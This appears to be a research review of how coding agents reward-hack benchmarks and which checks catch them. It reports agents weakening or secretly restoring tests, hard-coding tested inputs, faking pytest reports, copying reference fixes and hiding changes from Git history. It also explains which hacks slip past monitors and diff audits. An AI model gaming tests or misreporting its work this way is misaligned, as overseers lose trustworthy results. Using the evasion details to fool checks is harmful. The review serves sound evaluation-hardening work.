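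A mismatch between the two scores didn't count as cheating by itself. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the scores differed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other. The full method flagged none of the control runs as cheating, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. Because the control agent made no edits, the runs didn't test cases such as an honest agent changing the evaluation script's hash by fixing a bug in it.

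The four access regimes combined the two protections in every possible way. Locking the evaluator meant calculating the official score with the outside copy, whatever the agent had done to its own. Blocking the test data meant refusing any attempt by the training code to open it. The table shows the share of runs in which each kind of cheating succeeded:

| Access regime | Tampering, scripted attacks | Leakage, scripted attacks | Tampering, ordinary runs |
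|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks used prepared edits, so they tested the protections rather than the models. Leakage still worked when the evaluator was locked. The outside script calculated the score correctly but could not detect what the model had trained on, so the score was meaningless.

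In the ordinary runs, Atinafu and Cohen asked the agents to improve the score and didn't mention tampering. According to the abstract, locking the evaluator eliminated tampering attempts. But an agent can still edit its own copy of the script, and the lock only makes that edit useless. The 0% is therefore better read as the rate of effective tampering, and some agents may still have tried.

The 50% rate also needs careful interpretation because it combines two agent set-ups, called "naive" and "instruction", with the same number of runs each. If agents always edited the evaluation script in one set-up and never did in the other, the combined rate would be exactly 50%. That would also explain why two quite different models had the same rate. The paper doesn't give separate results for the two set-ups, so this is a guess, but the figure may reflect the effect of one set-up more than how often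 agents tamper.

The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5. Both are far weaker than current coding agents, which might tamper less often or more skilfully. The logs showed no leakage attempts in the ordinary runs, but they could miss files opened by a separate program that the agent's code started.

Locking the evaluator increased the median time of ordinary runs by about 25% to 31%. In the control runs, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger.

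### A clean rebuild, step by step

Wang and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. Together with the other work on isolation, it suggests this procedure for judging a finished run:

1. Export only the permitted changes. For the date bug, these might be edits to the library's source folder. This leaves behind any score file the agent wrote in advance and any settings file outside that folder. It would also discard part of an honest fix that needed to change an unlisted file, such as the project's list of required packages.

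2. Apply those changes to a clean machine image that the agent has never used. This removes replaced system programs, altered packages and programs still running in the background. But some tasks ask for exactly that kind of result, such as a working web server. Harbor warns that running processes don't carry over to its separate sandbox, so the agent has to save anything the tests need as a file.

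3. Restore every test and settings file, and delete any that the agent added. This stops weakened tests and the SWE-bench exploit. The harness should use the tests that go with the reference fix, because a correct fix can make an old test wrong, as in the SymPy task. Deleting new settings files can also break an honest solution that needs one.

4. Run the agent's code apart from the code that scores it. The agent's parser would receive "07/11/2025" and return a date, and a separate program that held the expected answer would compare the two. This stops the agent's code from changing the comparison or the report. It may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, and it doesn't suit tests that check how the code works internally.

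5. Compare hashes of the test files, settings and system programs with a list stored outside the container, both before and after the tests. This can reveal tampering that the other steps missed. Some files change during normal use, such as caches, so the list has to leave them out or they will cause false alarms.

Some of the agent's settings files are easy to miss when deleting them. The patch for SWE-bench Pro removed them from the repository's top folder, but pytest also loads them from subfolders. That gap seems to explain why most of the 171 remaining exploitable tasks were still exploitable. The new exploit worked only on Python projects, so it didn't apply to the 465 tasks in other languages.

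Even a complete list of settings files wouldn't be enough. The patch for SWE-bench Verified rejected any submission that touched a settings file, yet 400 of the 500 tasks remained exploitable. The new exploit was in ordinary source code, which has to run for the tests to check it. When it ran, it could print a false test report that the scoring code accepted. Most of the 100 tasks where the exploit failed came from Django, mainly because Django's test reports use a different format that the exploit didn't always imitate.

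The scoring code and the comparison with the expected answer both have to run where the agent's code can't reach them. The SWE-bench Pro patch moved only the scoring code to another machine, and that code still read a text log that the agent's code could influence.

Hu and colleagues' stricter evaluator calls the agent's function in an isolated process, converts the answer to text and compares it with the expected answer without using pytest. This blocks the three known hacks. Code that stops the program early returns no answer, which counts as a failure. An object designed to equal everything fails because the evaluator compares text. The evaluator also never loads pytest settings files.

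The stricter evaluator can also fail a submission for reasons unrelated to hacking, so Hu and colleagues confirm a hack only if the code contains one of the three known mechanisms, passes under pytest and fails under the stricter evaluator. However, the evaluator didn't stop models from special-casing the tests. After training, the Qwen models passed it mainly by hard-coding answers to the test cases. A secure harness therefore still needs tests whose answers the agent doesn't know.

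Ordinary unit tests are hard to separate in this way because many call several functions and inspect the returned objects. A diff audit provides some protection for those tests. The SWE-bench Verified exploit had to be in the submitted patch, where a reviewer could see code unrelated to the reported bug.

Hashes also miss changes in a running program's memory, because they cover only files. NetArena, which tests network management, ran the agent's code in the same process as the scoring code. Its patch checked whether the agent had altered the main scoring functions in memory and restored any that had changed. The patch didn't check a shared library that those functions used, and most tasks remained exploitable.

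The harness should also treat missing results as a failure. Terminal-Bench used to count an empty list of test results as a pass. The Berkeley checklist recommends running an agent that does nothing, because any task that gives it points has a faulty scorer.

### What stricter checks cost honest agents

Zhong and colleagues measured how often stronger defences reject good work. They had one agent attack a benchmark and a second, running on the same model, patch it. They kept a patch only if an honest solution still passed. On KernelBench, the final defences reduced the success rate of publicly known attacks from 62% to 0%.

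At first, however, those defences also rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. They blocked the standard method of loading custom graphics code, and nobody noticed because the check for honest work had used only the benchmark's reference solution, which didn't use that method. After the researchers had a model relax two of the defences, 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, the same as before hardening, and the known attacks still failed.

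The results were less clear-cut on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a model attempted each task honestly after every patch. Patching cut the success rate of attacks by a model without hints from 39% to 17%, but the success rate of known attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, so the stricter tests rejected about one in seven solutions that would previously have passed.

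One of these tasks was to debug a program that fits a statistical model. Some attackers had faked the signal that the fitting was complete, so the patch compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference version. This stopped the fake signal but also rejected legitimate programs that used regularization, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its data too closely, because regularization changes those calculations.

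## How much do final-state checks catch that command screening misses?

No published study appears to have measured this directly. A direct measurement needs one set of runs, a reliable way of knowing which of them contain a hack, and two verdicts on each run, one from a command screen and one from a final-state check. Every hack then falls into one of four groups:

| | Command screen flags it | Command screen misses it |
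|---|---|---|
| **Final-state check flags it** | Caught by both | Caught by final state only |
| **Final-state check misses it** | Caught by commands only | Caught by neither |

The top-right count is the number of cases that final-state checks catch and command screening misses. A second table of the same form, for the honest runs, would show how many false alarms the extra detection adds.

Two separate detection rates can't replace these counts. Suppose a screen catches 40 of 100 hacks and a final-state check catches 70 of the same 100. The overlap could be anywhere from 10 to 40, so the final-state check could add 30 to 60 hacks. If the rates come from different studies, even that range is unjustified, because the agents, tasks and definitions of a hack all differ. For example, it would be invalid to subtract the 44% that Bercovich and colleagues report for actions and outputs from a diff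 audit's score on another benchmark.

The labels also have to be independent of both methods. The FrogNano labels from Kim and colleagues aren't, because they exist only for runs that the rules had flagged. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* comes closer in design because it uses two detectors with different evidence. One is a judge that reads the final code but not the agent's tool calls. But the detectors' results are also used to define what counts as a hack, so there are no independent labels to score them against.

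*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors on the same kinds of run, using labels from human reviewers. A model that read only the task, the transcript and the score was right 36% of the time. A system that also used records from the software around the agent was right 96% of the time when it gave a verdict, or 84% if its 18 abstentions in 144 runs count as errors. Those records cover events during the run, such as which files reached the tests, so the gain doesn't come from final-state checks alone.

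### Tasks where every pass is a hack

Another way to get independent labels is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task description. In the date example, a "one-off" variant would change the expected answer from 3 April to 4 March, while the documentation still put the day first. A "conflicting" variant would keep the correct assertion and add a second one that expects 4 March.

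The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and report any test that is wrong. An agent that follows these instructions fails the task, so any pass counts as cheating, and nobody has to judge individual cases.

On the one-off variant of SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time. On the one-off variant of LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming-contest problems, its rate was 2.9%. *ImpossibleBench* sorts the cheating into four kinds:

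- Editing the tests.
- Special-casing the tested input.
- Returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with.
- Keeping a hidden record, such as how many times the test has called a function, so that the same input can give different answers.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of cases. Making the test files read-only stopped the edits but not the other three methods. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

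In the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 screened the transcripts of passing runs and caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. Both models are well behind current ones, which may catch more.

One of the missed runs shows what a final-state check could add. The task was to make Django's MySQL connection use new option names instead of outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote a correct fix, but when the test failed, it reversed the priority and gave backward compatibility as the reason. The monitor accepted that reason. The patch would have failed the original test, which checks that the new name takes priority, regardless of the agent's explanation.

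Comparing files and running the original test might not catch everything the monitors missed. An agent that passes a one-off task has either changed the test, which a file comparison reveals, or left code that gives the wrong answer, which the original test can reveal. But an object that equals everything also passes the original test, as does a function that gives the right answer on its first call and a wrong one on its second. Catching those two hacks requires a diff audit or a comparison that runs outside the agent's code. *ImpossibleBench* doesn't report running any of these checks on the missed runs, so we don't know how many they would have caught.

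The rule that any pass is a hack also has exceptions. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the reported hacks, the agent corrected a wrong test. This breaks an explicit instruction, but a user might welcome it.

Some of the altered test files can't run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, excluded 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. The original quality control missed these because it only required each altered test to fail on the reference fix, and a file that can't run also fails. An agent can pass such a task only by repairing or replacing the file. The broken tasks could lower the measured cheating rate for agents that prefer special-casing, and make a sensible repair look like cheating. The LiveCodeBench variants have only one broken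 task in each set of 103.

### The closest comparison on the same runs

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran newer models on the LiveCodeBench variants and applied several detectors to the same runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22%), all of them one-off tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Rates on this benchmark depend heavily on prompt wording. When Ghosh added one sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case tests, the number of tasks it cheated on fell from 22 of 60 to 1.

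Every hack that survived to the end was a special case in the solution. The detectors had 55 of these to find, along with 202 honest passes on which to raise false alarms:

| Detector | Evidence it used | Hacks caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | Full record of the run | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Model judge | The agent's final report | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Model judge | Final report and list of changed files | 55 of 55 | 4 of 202 |
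| Fixed rules | Tool calls, diff and network counters | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |

On these runs, a final-state check could not have added anything to a model that read the full record. But the record includes the text of every edit, and the programs were single functions, so a model that read the edits had in effect read the final code. These runs therefore don't test screening by commands alone.

The perfect score from the final report depended on Ghosh asking each agent, after it had passed, to tell the user what it had changed and anything the user should know. All 55 reports admitted the special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 runs, so a judge that read only unprompted messages would have had almost no evidence of it.

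The fixed rules did much worse, even though they could use the diff. Most of them looked for edited test files, files read from outside the working folder and attempts to use the network, but an agent can write a special case without doing any of these. One rule searched the solution for values copied from the tests. It caught 20 of the 44 hacks that Ghosh held out for testing it, with no false alarms. It missed special cases that contained no distinctive value, such as a branch that returns 0 when the input is 0. The first version of the rules lacked this search and caught only one of 11 hacks in a pilot.

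All 55 solutions failed the hidden copies of the original tests. This follows from how the tasks work, since code that meets a wrong assertion has to fail the right one. The result therefore can't be used to fill in the table with 28 hacks caught only by final-state checks and 27 caught by both methods. For the same reason, Ghosh treats the hidden tests as the source of the labels, not as a detector. The "command" side also includes rules applied to the diff.

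Screening for suspicious patterns of work wouldn't have helped much either. The number of consecutive failed test runs separated hacks from other runs no better than chance (an AUC of 0.52). In 16 of the 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first attempt, before running any test.

In three runs, the record showed test tampering that was not visible in the final files. Sonnet edited the test file to disable the impossible assertion, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. In one of these runs, it then passed the tests by special-casing. A final-state check would have caught the special case in that run but missed the tampering, so the result of a comparison depends on whether it counts hacked runs or individual hacks.

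All the agents and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, were Anthropic models. The results may not apply to other models or to large repositories, where *ImpossibleBench* found monitors much less reliable.

### Three final-state checks on the same programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, November 2025, revised May 2026) compares three final-state checks but doesn't test command screening. Most of its tasks can be solved honestly.

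Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Codex used GPT-5, Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem statement, a solution file, the visible test cases and a script to run them, and it could edit all four. The checks were:

- Held-out tests, set aside at random. A solution was suspicious if it passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. The agents didn't know that these tests existed.
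- Edit detection, which flagged any change to the test cases or the test script, including deletion.
- Model judges, which classified each solution as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A judge received only the problem statement and the final solution file. It saw no commands and no reasoning, so it too was a final-state check.

A person then reviewed 27 solutions, including the flagged ones. Gabor and colleagues counted hard-coded answers and altered tests as reward hacking. They put heuristics, shortcuts that work for many inputs but don't solve the problem in general, in a separate category of misaligned behaviour. One heuristic searched for the answer when the input was small and returned 0 when it was large.

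Nine of the 154 problems had unfair test cases, some of which rejected valid answers while others were wrong. The 27 runs on these nine problems produced 9 of the 14 hacks, and the 435 runs on the other 145 problems produced the remaining five. Those five are the clearer cases of cheating, because it is debatable whether an agent cheats by hard-coding an answer when no honest solution can pass.

Gabor and colleagues scored the judges only on Codex and Claude Code. By the counts in the paper's tables, the three checks did as follows on those 308 runs:

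| Check | Hacks caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 6 of 11 | 6 of 297 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 9 of 11 | 3 of 297 |
| Edit detection | 0 of 11 | 0 of 297 |

Held-out tests could have added little to the GPT-5 judge. GPT-5 missed no known hacks on the 145 fair problems, so the tests could only have added false alarms there. On the nine unfair problems, the tests could have caught at most two hacks that GPT-5 missed, both on one problem with a wrong test case. GPT-5 couldn't see the test cases, so code written to satisfy the wrong one may have looked like an honest mistake.

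These numbers are very small. The paper's text gives 12 positive cases for testing the judges, but its results tables contain 11, and each judge's totals add up only with 11. Only four of those cases came from fair problems. A 95% confidence interval around 9 of 11 runs from about 52% to 95% and overlaps widely with the interval for the held-out tests. The labels are also incomplete. Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the solutions that nothing had flagged, so a hack that escaped every check would probably count as honest.

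The text and tables disagree in two other places. According to the text, all three of Claude Code's hard-coded solutions to fair problems failed the visible tests, but in the table, two failed and one passed. Gemini deleted the test script in six cases according to one passage, but in five according to the table and an appendix.

Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the benchmark's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly.

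The hard-coded solutions that failed the visible tests did so because Claude Code had hard-coded only some of the answers. In many cases it then attempted a real solution. A study that examines only passing runs would miss this hard-coding, but the judge could detect it because the hard-coded answers were still in the file.

Edit detection can also flag changes that aren't reward hacking. Gemini deleted test files, but in every case its solution was correct and had already passed, so it gained nothing from the deletion. In one transcript, it had planned from the start to remove the test file once it finished. Gemini also edited the test script once, removing the time limit before a final test run. Gabor and colleagues count that as a hack, though the submitted solution was correct even under the original script. The judge couldn't have detected the edit because it read only the solution file.

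Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger codebases. A contest solution is unusually easy to judge because it is one short file with a complete specification.

### Attempts that fail but leave traces

A much larger dataset shows how many attempted hacks a test-based check can miss. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on contest problems. It labelled each run for whether the final files showed an attempted hack and whether the hack had worked, meaning that the solution passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

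In the part of the test set where the model could edit the tests, 2,478 of 15,200 runs contained an attempt to game them, and only 333 of those attempts worked. Checking for solutions that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones would therefore have found 13% of the attempts, although the other 87% were still visible in the files.

Simple features of those files were enough to detect most attempts. A statistical classifier that used 22 features and no language model had an AUC of 0.985 when it compared runs of the same problem. Without the seven features based on test inputs and outputs in the code, its AUC was still 0.988 when the tests were editable, but it fell to chance level (0.500) when they were read-only. Checks for altered tests and checks for special-casing catch different hacks, so a high score on one kind of hack is not evidence that a classifier can detect the other.

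These scores probably overstate how much final-state checks catch. The judge that assigned the labels also worked from the final files, so it couldn't label a hack that left no trace in them. The prompt instructed the model to pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only setting it explicitly allowed solutions that recognise the example inputs. The model's hacks were probably cruder than those of Claude Sonnet 5.5, many of which contained no copied test values.

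### Does evidence of state help a monitor?

An audit that can't separate hacking from honest failure will flag a lot of bad but honest code. Kezendirane tested whether monitors could tell the two apart, using the order-matching task in which undoing an exploit shows whether it raised the score. The labels came from replaying each run in a fresh simulator, so they didn't depend on any monitor's output.

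In the main set of 60 runs, a small Llama agent attempted a known exploit in 14 and failed honestly in 35. Each monitor judged the runs twice, first from a log of the agent's actions and their results, then from the same log plus a list of the state changes each action caused. For example, the list included whether any evidence supported an order when the agent marked it complete.

| Monitor | Log only: exploits caught, honest failures flagged | Log and state changes: exploits caught, honest failures flagged |
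|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 10 of 14, 10 of 35 | 13 of 14, 20 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, first prompt | 10 of 14, 1 of 35 | 6 of 14, 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 11 of 14, 3 of 35 | 9 of 14, 1 of 35 |

The extra evidence made the small monitor more suspicious of all agents and made Gemini catch fewer exploits, even though the evidence almost gave away the answer. With so few exploits, a difference of two or four could be chance. But the result suggests that evidence about state helps little if the monitor can't use it well.

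Two fixed rules did better than any model, catching all 14 exploits and flagging one honest failure. They had an advantage because they apply the same definitions as the labels. The task also suits rules unusually well. The agent had no shell and could act only through ten named tools, so a rule could look up exactly what each action did to the orders.

The rules flagged none of 25 scripted examples of an exploit they weren't written to detect. The agent added orders that weren't part of the task and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed. Gemini also flagged none, even with a prompt that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. Most of its explanations mentioned the extra orders, but it classified the runs as incomplete work. The Llama monitor, using only the log, flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar-looking honest runs.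 However, every explanation it gave incorrectly described the agent as removing required orders.

Recalculating the score without the extra orders exposes this exploit, but only if someone knows to leave them out. Kezendirane suggests asking a monitor to do the recalculation, but hasn't tested the idea.

### Why each method misses what the other catches

An agent can weaken the date test with an editing tool, with `sed`, with a Python script or by restoring an older version of the file. A command screen has to recognise each route, but all of them leave the same altered assertion, so one comparison with the original file catches every case. The comparison also works when the agent disguises the command. Ghosh's 160 scripted runs included tests altered by an encoded script and a test file replaced by a link to another file. The fixed rules, which could use the diff, caught both kinds. They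 missed only one case that involved a separate helper file and the special cases that hid the tested values behind a hash, which disguises the code itself rather than the command that wrote it.

Comparing the repository's initial and final states misses edits that the agent reversed and actions that changed nothing, such as a blocked request for the developers' fix. Only a record of the commands contains these. A diff audit can still find some failed attempts, such as a hard-coded answer that remains in the code even though the test still failed.

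Some reward hacks can be detected only from the agent's trajectory. Li and colleagues argue that this is true of all of them, because reward hacking is a property of how an agent obtained its reward. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, describes a run in which o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers and instead copied precomputed answers from a file meant for the grader. The output was correct, and only a monitor of file reads exposed the shortcut. But other hacks can be detected without the trajectory. An assertion that accepts any date is evidence of a hack, however it came about. In another of Thaman's examples, an agent skipped steps in a machine-learning task and still submitted a report and a model file that passed every automatic check. Recalculating the results on hidden data exposed the hack.

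The next table applies this reasoning to particular hacks. The entries are judgements about what each check can detect, not measured rates, and are based on a command screen that stores outputs as well as commands.

| Hack | Command screen | Diff audit | Held-out or regenerated tests | Integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened or deleted test, left that way | Sometimes, depending on the command | Yes | Only if they cover the faulty behaviour | Yes |
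| Test weakened, then restored | Yes | No | No | No |
| Settings changed to skip a failing test | Sometimes | Yes, if the file is in the diff | Only if they run with clean settings | Yes |
| Scoring script altered outside the repository | Sometimes | No | Only if a clean copy does the scoring | Yes |
| Special case for a tested input | Only if it reads the code | Usually | Usually | No |
| Special case that fails the visible tests | Only if it reads the code | Usually | They show a wrong answer, not an attempt | No |
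| Heuristic that works for most inputs | Only if it reads the code | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Object that equals any expected value | Only if it reads the code | Usually | Only if the comparison runs outside the agent's code | No |
| Reference fix copied from elsewhere | Yes, if the record shows the source | No | No | No |
| Blocked attempt to download the fix | Yes | No | No | No |

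## Which hacks leave no trace in the final state?

An agent that works out how to repair a date parser and an agent that copies the developers' fix leave the same line of code, so any check of the final state alone must pass both or flag both.

### Why identical states get identical verdicts

If an honest run and a hacked run end in the same state, a fixed rule returns the same verdict for both. A model judge's verdict may vary between readings, but it is equally likely to flag either run, so its detection rate on the hacked run equals its false-alarm rate on the honest one. Adding a diff audit to held-out tests doesn't help, because the files they check are identical in both runs.

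Two runs rarely leave exactly the same files behind if temporary files are counted. For example, an agent that downloaded the fix might leave a copy in a temporary folder. But a clean rebuild discards such leftovers along with any tampering, so an auditor who wants them has to save the agent's container first.

The argument also applies outside code repair. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, gives an example from CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents exploit known software flaws. One task was to make a server hang by using a particular flaw, but GPT-4o instead overwhelmed the server with data until it stopped responding. The scoring system recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped. Hamin and Edelman report that at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal version of the benchmark succeeded by crashing the server in such ways.

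*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result about training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model whenever an automatic verifier accepts its response. Suppose a verifier accepts 100 responses. Whether all 100 are correct or 20 are wrong, the model earns the same rewards, so training proceeds in the same way and produces the same kind of record. A monitor that uses only this record will raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

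It also follows that a monitor isn't guaranteed to identify which accepted responses are wrong, even when some are known to be. Likewise, no adjustment to training based on the record alone can guarantee fewer wrong responses without also risking the loss of correct ones.

The proofs assume the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. They compare cases with the same prompts, starting model and training method. Most importantly, they assume the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions. A reviewer who reads the accepted code and knows what it should do has extra information, so the theorem doesn't imply that the reviewer will fail.

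Moya and colleagues recommend adding that information through audits that check whether particular accepted responses are correct. In one experiment, a small model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct it, 95.2% of responses were correct.

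Those audits wouldn't catch a copied fix. Moya and colleagues define a hack as a wrong response that the verifier accepts, but a copied fix is usually right. The auditor lacks information about where the fix came from.

### How many fixes do agents copy?

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 audit by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and its own coding model. Cursor used a model to classify 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro by whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The classifying model was given the problem statement and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed.

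The auditor found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the developers' change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history.

Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that replaced the repository's history with a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries, which distribute software libraries. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

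The fall is much smaller than the amount of copying:

```
solved by retrieval:            0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9 points
solved without retrieval:       87.1 − 54.9 = 32.2 points
score in the stricter harness:                73.0 points
retrieved before, solved now:   73.0 − 32.2 = 40.8 points
```

On these figures, the agent could solve about 74% (40.8 ÷ 54.9) of the tasks whose fixes it had previously retrieved, so it apparently copied many answers that it could have worked out.

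This calculation assumes that the agent again solved every task it had solved without retrieval and again failed every task it had failed. Repeated runs are rarely so consistent. But even if the agent had solved all of the 12.9% it failed the first time, it would still have solved just over half of the tasks whose solutions it had previously copied.

The calculation also relies on the auditor's labels, and Jain reports no comparison with human reviewers. A solution in the stricter harness also doesn't prove that the agent worked out the fix itself. The model may have remembered it from training, or found it in a newer release on one of the permitted package registries. CAISI saw o3 use a package manager to install the latest version of a library and read the corrected code.

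Some of the 14-point drop may not reflect a lack of coding ability. Blocking the web also removes documentation that an honest agent might need, and an agent may need the reference fix to pass hidden tests that require a detail the task never states.

Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that public scores are unreliable, because it promotes its own private benchmark and sells Composer 2.5, which competes with Opus. But its own model had the study's largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

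*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) supports the main conclusion with a more direct check. It found that a leading model had copied reference fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them (68%). Because the check compares results on the same tasks, it doesn't need the main assumption in the Cursor calculation, though the model may have remembered some of the fixes.

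Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, found a similar pattern in three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual. Three judge models read each trajectory and counted a shortcut as successful if the agent had obtained hidden information and benefited from it. In this study, code that an agent said it remembered from training also counted. The table compares these results with Cursor's.

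| Model | Score, open network | Solved with a shortcut | Score, restricted network | Solved with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max (Cursor, SWE-bench Pro) | 87.1% | About 55% | 73.0% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% | 26.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 63.9% | 75.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 35.7% | 71.2% | 15.2% |

With the network off, almost all the successful shortcuts in Ludwig and colleagues' runs came from memory. These shortcuts are hard to judge because the evidence is what the agent writes about remembering the code. Human reviewers agreed with the judges about successful shortcuts in 93% of a sample of Qwen runs with the network on, but only 70% with it off.

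CAISI's own rates are far lower. On SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman report that at least 0.1% of runs succeeded through what they call solution contamination and at least 0.2% through grader gaming. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at least 0.3% succeeded through solution contamination. People confirmed each case, but the search tool could have missed others. The runs also came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Of these models, only o3 solved SWE-bench Verified tasks by looking up newer code, in two of 498 tasks. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

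### Reading hidden tests and answers

An agent that obtains the hidden tests doesn't need the reference fix to pass them. Jain mentions a run in which the agent found hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they expected. A diff would show that message, but an honest fix might contain it too. An agent can also use the hidden tests as a more detailed specification and write a sound general solution, in which case the diff shows only good code.

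Sometimes the patch contains a detail that the agent shouldn't have known, such as the function name `get_annotation`, which the hidden pylint tests require but the task doesn't state. An agent that uses this name might have read the tests, guessed well or remembered the project. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass such underspecified tests, so the name alone doesn't prove that the agent looked it up.

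When the answer is a short string or number, even these clues are missing, because the correct answer is the same however the agent got it. Cybench agents submit a secret string to prove that they have broken into a system. CAISI found that GPT-5 got the string from solutions published online in three cases, and o3 did so in one. It also found that agents had discovered an answer in a configuration file left within their reach. Similarly, a model file doesn't show whether the training data included the test labels, as it did in Atinafu and Cohen's leakage runs.

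MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites two examples of agents looking for grading material. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using various methods to obtain the grading rubric. Anthropic found two successful and 16 failed attempts to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, another benchmark.

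### Changes undone before the end

Disabling a test and then restoring it leaves no trace in the final state, but it can't raise a score calculated from that state. For example, if a date parser is still faulty, the restored test that detects the fault will fail when the harness runs it.

A change that leaves no trace in the final state still matters when someone relies on something that happened during the run. A user may accept the agent's report that all tests passed, or a code-hosting site may merge code while its review rule is off. Rerunning the tests after the agent stops protects the score, but finding the deception requires a record that the agent can't edit.

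The repository's history may not be a reliable record. Anthropic reports that, in a rare case during internal testing, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview kept disallowed file changes out of the Git history.

### Shortcuts that pass every test

Some hacks leave evidence that the chosen tests don't detect. The heuristic solutions in *EvilGenie* passed every test because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly, but the shortcut was still in the code, so better tests or a careful reader could find it. A shortcut that gives the right result on every input the requirement covers is a solution to the programming task.

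*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a stronger set of tests can find in security repairs. In an older style of benchmark, a patch passes if one input that used to crash the program no longer does. An agent can pass by adding a check at the point of the crash without repairing the cause.

In one example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler used the wrong limit when deciding whether to pack a function's arguments into a list. A later part of the program then read a single value as a list and crashed. The developers corrected the limit. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped the reported crash but left similar operations vulnerable and let some inputs silently produce wrong results.

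Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 such repairs and tested 11 agents on it. The top three passed the original crash test on more than 97% of tasks. Adding other crashing inputs lowered their pass rates to between 75% and 82%, and also requiring the program to behave correctly on ordinary inputs lowered them to about half. All of these failures were visible in the final state, but none proves that an agent knew its repair was superficial.

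### Sealing the history and the network

If a final-state check can't detect a copied fix, the benchmark has to keep the fix away from the agent. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes how difficult this was at Poolside, an AI company. Over one weekend, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro, to about 64%, without a similar gain on other benchmarks. That difference was reason for suspicion even if no single patch looked suspicious.

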